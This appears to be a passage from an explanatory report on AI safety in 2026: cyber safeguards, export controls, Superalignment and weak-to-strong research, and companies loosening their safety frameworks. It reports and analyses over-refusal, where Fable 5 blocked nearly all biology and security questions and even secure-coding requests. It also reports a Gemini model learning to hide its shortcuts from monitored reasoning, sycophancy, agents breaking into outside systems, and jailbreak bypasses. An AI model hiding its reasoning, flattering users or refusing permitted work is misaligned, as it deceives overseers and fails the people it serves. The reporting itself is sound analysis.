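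In return, defenders got a head start. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and CyberScoop described patching as a bottleneck. It cited a joint report in which three security organisations said they expected attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. By November repairs had sped up a great deal. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Nobody has worked out how much of this is due to Glasswing, but it fits the complementarity claim fairly well, since a more capable model helped people make software safer.

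### What it costs to screen requests

In June, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and estimate whether they are dangerous. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal for flagged requests unless they switch on the same fallback.

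Many security tasks are "dual use", meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
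| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third row a safety margin. A hypothetical example shows why it produces so many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million requests come from attackers. On a lenient setting, the classifier blocks 90 of those and 1,000 harmless requests. On a strict setting, it blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 20,000 harmless ones. The strict setting therefore stops nine more attacks but wrongly refuses 19,000 more requests, or about 2,100 for each additional attack stopped. If a wrongful refusal wastes $5 of a customer's time, stopping one more attack costs about $10,600.

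That is well worth it if the attack would have done $1 million of damage. But the seller loses the annoyed customers and pays for little of the damage, as with the skipped safety test described earlier, so the seller benefits more from a lenient setting. Anthropic chose a strict one. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and in the month before release it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

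Screening can refuse far fewer legitimate requests and use much less computing when the forbidden subject is narrow. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested filters aimed at chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% and needed a fortieth of the computing of a baseline classifier that read whole exchanges. Most of the saving in computing comes from running a less demanding check on all traffic first and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. Anthropic later used a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious ones to a further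 check, and the model diverts fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did.

Fable 5's safeguards were much broader. They applied to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but almost all of the burden fell on a few professions.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, an outside company that tests models, measured the effect of these safeguards. Vals found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th. Its score on Vals' overall index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The safeguards would barely affect an accountant's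 work, but they left biologists with what was in effect the older model.

Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of offensive security researchers at IBM, also complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media reported that another security veteran set off the filters by asking for secure code. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, and the people who ask for it are often the ones who fix software.

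The safeguards also reduced privacy, because Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over secret test questions.

With these safeguards, Fable 5 seemed hard to misuse. In Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on offensive tasks. Outsiders who tried to evade them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

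Anthropic has since reduced the burden on defenders by checking who they are. In October it began letting security professionals apply for three tiers of access to models with less blocking. This should spare many of them wrongful refusals, but it also means a private company decides who may defend themselves with the best tools. OpenAI vets security researchers in a similar way.

### The government takes Fable 5 offline

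On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that officials also told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

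Researchers at Amazon reported the bypass. Anthropic tested it and concluded that it gave attackers nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also said that the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. S&P Global reported that a department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

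The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

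If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the order resembles the badly designed rule in the earlier example, because it caused a lot of disruption and gave little protection. Customers lost the product for nearly three weeks and got back a slightly more obstructive version. People who distrust regulators can fairly cite the case, but it is weaker evidence against a law with published criteria. Anthropic, which asked for such a law, objected to this order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

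Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. If other companies conclude the same, they may say less about what their models can do.

### Removing the skill from an open model

Moonshot could not rely on classifiers, because it publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. Once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot cannot monitor what they do, update the safeguards or take the model back, so the protection has to be in the model itself.

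While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each was given source code, a short hint and three attempts per task to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

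The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, cutting it from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. Most of the skill seems to come from programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining its product.

Moonshot probably gave up little commercially. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Those scores do not show how the removal affected general coding, which would require running the unfiltered version on the same test. On hacking, the released model did fall behind an open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The unfiltered version would have beaten that score.

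Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company argued that its model was still weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is strange because everyone has access to the full capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the maker of a closed model can limit access by refusing an attacker's requests or closing the account.

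Anthropic's rules also depend on what others have released. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but allows it to find the rest. This is sensible up to a point, since refusing what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody and hinders defenders. But it also means that each release by a less careful company lowers the standard for more careful ones.

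### Attackers who use something else

A joint British and American test of the earlier Kimi K3 shows that safeguards vary widely between companies. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The model was less skilled than the best American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American model. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. If so, American companies' filters benefit more than their own customers, because a rival cannot train its model on answers that the filters block.

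By the autumn, attackers had found models good enough to help them. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed software frameworks built for authorised security tests, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

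Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview could hardly have prevented attacks like these, because they did not depend on discovering unknown flaws. Filters on Fable 5 don't affect people running open models, and they don't address a company's own agents breaking into outside systems, which also happened in 2026.

The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This gives some support to those who would rather improve defences than restrict models. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and fewer of them will escape harm as attacks become cheaper. The hospital or small business that needs better security pays for it, whichever company built the attacker's model.

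A week later the AI Security Institute published a result that makes ordinary practice look less adequate. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to succeed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

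The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute tested the models with their safeguards off, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same help, and a real company might notice the intrusion and respond. The result is best read as a measure of the capabilities the safeguards have to block. The institute said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk under the company's own safety framework.

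According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install patches within hours. OpenAI can keep screening requests to its own models indefinitely, but the advice is urgent because open models are improving quickly too. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks as its predecessor, even after Moonshot had tried to make it worse at them.

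## OpenAI's Superalignment team and safety research run by companies

The safeguards on Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro deal with existing models, but companies also study how to control models that nobody has built yet. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says new methods are needed because training with human feedback relies on people being able to judge what a model does, and they would not be able to judge a system much smarter than they are.

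The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at very large scale. This required a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to check, and a way to test the result, partly by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's tests caught them. This is the most ambitious version of the claim that innovation and safety are complementary, because a more capable AI would do the safety research itself.

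OpenAI did not say what it would do if the team failed. It wrote in a footnote that it hoped the team's findings would, in that case, let the company and others "plan appropriately". It also wrote that managing the risks would require new institutions for governance, so at that point it was not claiming that safety research by companies would be enough.

### The missing computing power

The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback. They resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members into the company's wider research groups (Fortune, 2024).

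Leike explained his reasons publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Palazzolo writes in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also thought the team had too little say over the company's work, and that the disagreements had reached a "breaking point".

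Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips in between. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously, out of fear for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

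It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke the promise, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI still had time to keep the promise in May 2024. The company could also have counted other teams' work, because it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team alone and expected other teams to contribute. The promise had little value because it was vague enough to be difficult to break.

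The promise should also have become easier to keep over time, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind AI has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If OpenAI's own supply grew at that rate, the promised amount would be about 6% of the total after one year and 0.6% after three. The refusals came in the year when the promise would have taken the largest share of OpenAI's computing power.

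Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they were grateful for his work and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to emphasise testing models under development over theories about future ones, and called for a "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its main research arm so that they would not work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, gave the change some credit but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the model builders may well notice problems earlier. But safety experiments compete with product training for chips, and the team had lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its share.

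### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from the problem that a future model might write a million lines of code that no human could check. If people rated the code anyway, their ratings would contain mistakes, and the model might learn the mistakes. The researchers had no superhuman model to study, so they let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a large one the part of the superhuman system. The experiment had three steps:

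1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained the large model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure was the "performance gap recovered",

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

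where the student is the large model trained on flawed labels and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would score zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student recovered only about 25%. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

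The method worked less well on chess puzzles. With the smallest teachers, students recovered almost nothing, though using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped. The results were worst on the task closest to the method's purpose, training reward models like the one behind InstructGPT, where students usually recovered about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback training would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

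"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also describes two ways its analogy could mislead. The large models had already been trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. And a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, which could make human errors easier to copy than the small model's errors were. The confidence technique has a further difficulty because it teaches a model to overrule its supervisor, which is an improvement only if the model is right about what the supervisor wanted.

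Still, this was useful research. The team published its code, and other researchers could repeat the experiment with small models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived mathematical limits on how far a student can surpass its teacher, and found that the teacher needs to be well calibrated and that too much training on its labels does harm. The work could also save companies money by letting them train good models from cheap, flawed labels. According to Kahn's sources, the shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

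### What companies choose to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The report, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also considers why a company would pay for research on each topic: to improve its reputation, to satisfy regulators, or to make its products more useful.

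| Topic | Papers | Likely effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful assistants |
| Understanding what happens inside models | 19 | Indirect, but could help design better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses, may lower peak performance |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Some lessons for improving capabilities |
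| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less capable and less valuable |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Unlikely to help soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Small models made to misbehave for study | 1 | Little |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Helpful as agents spread |

The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and the largest is also the most useful for products. But usefulness does not fully explain which topics companies study. Honest models would be easy to sell, yet only three papers were about honesty. Anthropic also did much of the research on how models work internally, where the commercial benefit is distant. Delaney and colleagues suggest this work may reflect the company's history and values, or the fact that such research attracts talented staff.

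They think companies develop tests for dangerous capabilities partly because governments increasingly require them. If they are right, some of companies' safety work exists because of regulation, which complicates the claim that this work makes regulation unnecessary.

A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth came from researchers outside the established safety organisations. Nearly half of the safety papers are about understanding how models work internally or training them to behave. Only five study models made to misbehave, and nine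 are about "control", or keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

Conference papers are an incomplete record because much safety work appears only on blogs and companies keep some research private. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* classified the same three companies' public output by title and found that safety's share rose at OpenAI and fell steeply at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. One also made the more basic objection that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what share of all research is safety. Outsiders also can't calculate safety's share of computing power, which is why the public learned about the missing 20% from anonymous employees.

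*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and several universities, and found that the companies concentrate on pre-release work such as alignment and testing. Harm to other people, however, mostly happens after release.

### What only a company can find out

The best argument for safety research run by companies is that they have access to the models. Stanford HAI reports that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models and that the most capable ones are also the least transparent. A university could not have run the o3 experiment on reward-seeking, because the experiment needed versions of the model saved during a private training run. Companies also have the computing power and many of the most experienced people.

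Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The penalty partly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

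Google gives this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and any competitor can now avoid the same mistake. Companies can also share such lessons through the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI companies cooperate on safety. Its *Publications* include a January 2026 brief on monitoring written reasoning.

### Knowing about a danger and having to act on it

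Google's lesson is cheap to follow, but others are expensive. For those, the claim that research is sufficient leaves out a step, because research produces knowledge and someone must still be bound to act on it. The invented company from earlier skipped a $100 million test because most of the damage would fall on other people. Suppose its researchers discover the danger for free, but the repair would cost as much as the test and prevent the same damage. The company would be spending $100 million to save itself $20 million, so it would have no financial reason to fix the problem even though it knows exactly what is wrong.

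Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it can also discourage them from studying the risks of their products too closely. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may be more likely to lose a negligence case if its own research had shown that a product was unsafe.

Companies sometimes act on what they find. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do to other people's software, and Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data after noticing its model's progress. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. At least the first of these decisions cost the company sales.

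In other cases, OpenAI overrode warnings. By its account, some expert testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off before its release in April 2025. OpenAI released it anyway because users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The leadership also turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, even though it had said that the problem the team was working on could lead to human extinction.

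The companies' executives had the final say in all of these decisions, good and bad. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to June 2026. The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent.

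## Companies' own rules for when to hold a model back

Some companies have tried to decide in advance when to hold a model back. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

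In a typical framework, the company lists capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping people make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models against these thresholds. If a model has crossed one, the company must add certain safeguards before going further, and if the safeguards are not ready, it must hold the model back or stop developing it.

Under one threshold in the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a model needed "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protection if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. This protection included filters against misuse and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. The levels are based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

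Rules for when to hold a model back are attractive because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it has. But these rules restrain a company only if the tests detect the danger and the company still follows the rules when doing so becomes expensive.

### From a promise to pause to the freedom to pause

Anthropic's first policy said "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic argued that this would give it a reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would be the only way to build the next model. The company has revised the policy many times since, as Anthropic (2026) records on its page of updates:

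| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Rewrites the thresholds and safeguards, and requires tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and splits the one for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
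| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with published goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still pause if it wants to |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

With version 2.0, Anthropic voluntarily published a list of ways it had broken its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Its remedies included doubling the time allowed between tests.

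The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also softened what the company had to do if a model needed ASL-3 protection that was not ready. Anthropic said it would act promptly to reduce the risk, and it could use temporary measures that were quicker to put in place. It had to withdraw the model or pause training only if those measures were not good enough. A footnote added that if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would then add little to the danger.

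Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The policy led Anthropic to put expensive safeguards on a commercial product, but the company had first made the security requirement easier to meet.

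Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the earlier promise as a commitment to stop both development and deployment if adequate protection was not ready before the next level. The new version opens with recommendations for the whole industry and puts Anthropic's commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

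Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said the tests were less clear-cut than it had hoped. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

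These arguments are reasonable, but they count against the sufficiency claim. Anthropic had concluded that it could not keep a burdensome safety rule that did not bind its competitors, which is the usual economic argument for a law.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* noted that the company would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even where the policy did not require it, a freedom every company has. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0, including the appendix on competitors.

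In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes goals with target dates and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a policy on how fast AI development should go, which the original promise to pause also addressed.

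On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So a company may hold models back even when no rule requires it. But the company decides when the pause ends, and nobody outside can object if it ends early.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

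OpenAI's first framework, which it labelled a beta version, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them.

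The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept only the top two levels. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks, saying it would handle it through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. The framework now covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

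It also had a new clause, in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that real-world risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

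OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous and so limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could help. This makes sense for misuse, since refusing help that people can get elsewhere protects hardly anyone.

The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each model is a separate source of danger. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 3% chance of causing an accident, which safeguards would cut to 1%, and that the accidents are independent. If only the first company drops its safeguards, the chance of at least one accident is

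$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.99 \approx 4.0\%.$$

If the second company follows, the chance rises to $1 - 0.97^2 \approx 5.9\%$. The first company's recklessness does not make the second company's precautions less useful.

The condition that OpenAI must stay safer than its rival limits how far it can lower its standard, but a third company with a similar clause could then compare itself with that lower standard. Moonshot and Anthropic made similar comparisons for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than theirs and more detailed than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

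OpenAI's 2025 framework did not forbid releasing a model rated Critical if the safeguards were good enough, and the company's leaders made the final decision on whether they were. GPT-6 Astra later received that rating. OpenAI changed its safety rules again in November 2026, after a series of incidents with its agents.

### Can one careful company pull up the rest?

Dario Amodei has long argued that competition can also strengthen safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. Publishing detailed analyses of risk also helps the public oversee the whole industry.

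Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, for example, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, particularly in an industry where a few researchers are worth a great deal to their employers. This pressure works best for practices that potential employees can see and care about.

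Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. It works better for the company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that wants to set an example for safety therefore has to build the most capable models it can, which pushes its rivals to build theirs faster. The same reasoning can excuse almost any acceleration. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but defended the third version of the scaling policy, which Calvin also criticised, as necessary for flexibility.

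Amodei claims that AI is less risky overall than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Testing this would require knowing how many safety practices other companies copied from Anthropic, how many they would have adopted anyway, and how much faster the field moved because of Anthropic. Nobody has good numbers for any of these. The dispute over whether Christiano's work on human feedback did more harm than good was hard to settle for the same reason.

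The spread of safety frameworks is probably the best evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Governments deserve part of the credit, because companies promised them at a Seoul summit in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks, and most of the twelve did so afterwards. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most such measures were still voluntary.

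Frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, and some of those laws now make frameworks compulsory. If GovAI is right, the race to the top has been a good way to develop external constraints, which is different from doing without them.

Companies have loosened their promises to hold models back, which counts against the claim that innovation and safety do not conflict. Anthropic was the first to promise a pause, and it gave up that promise because its competitors had not made a strong enough one. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's worst partly through luck.

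### What the frameworks commit companies to

The number of frameworks does not show whether companies copied the parts that matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and explained each score with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improving it.

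The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their totals are 50% and 40%, but the ceiling is 70%.

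| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

These figures help test how strong the race to the top is. In a strong race, companies would copy each other's best practices and the median would come close to the ceiling. The gap between the two is largest in governance, where copying should be easiest because appointing someone or setting up an audit requires no new science. Anthropic has had an executive in charge of its policy since the first version in 2023. Two years later, it scored 75% for having a dedicated risk officer, while three companies scored 25% and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

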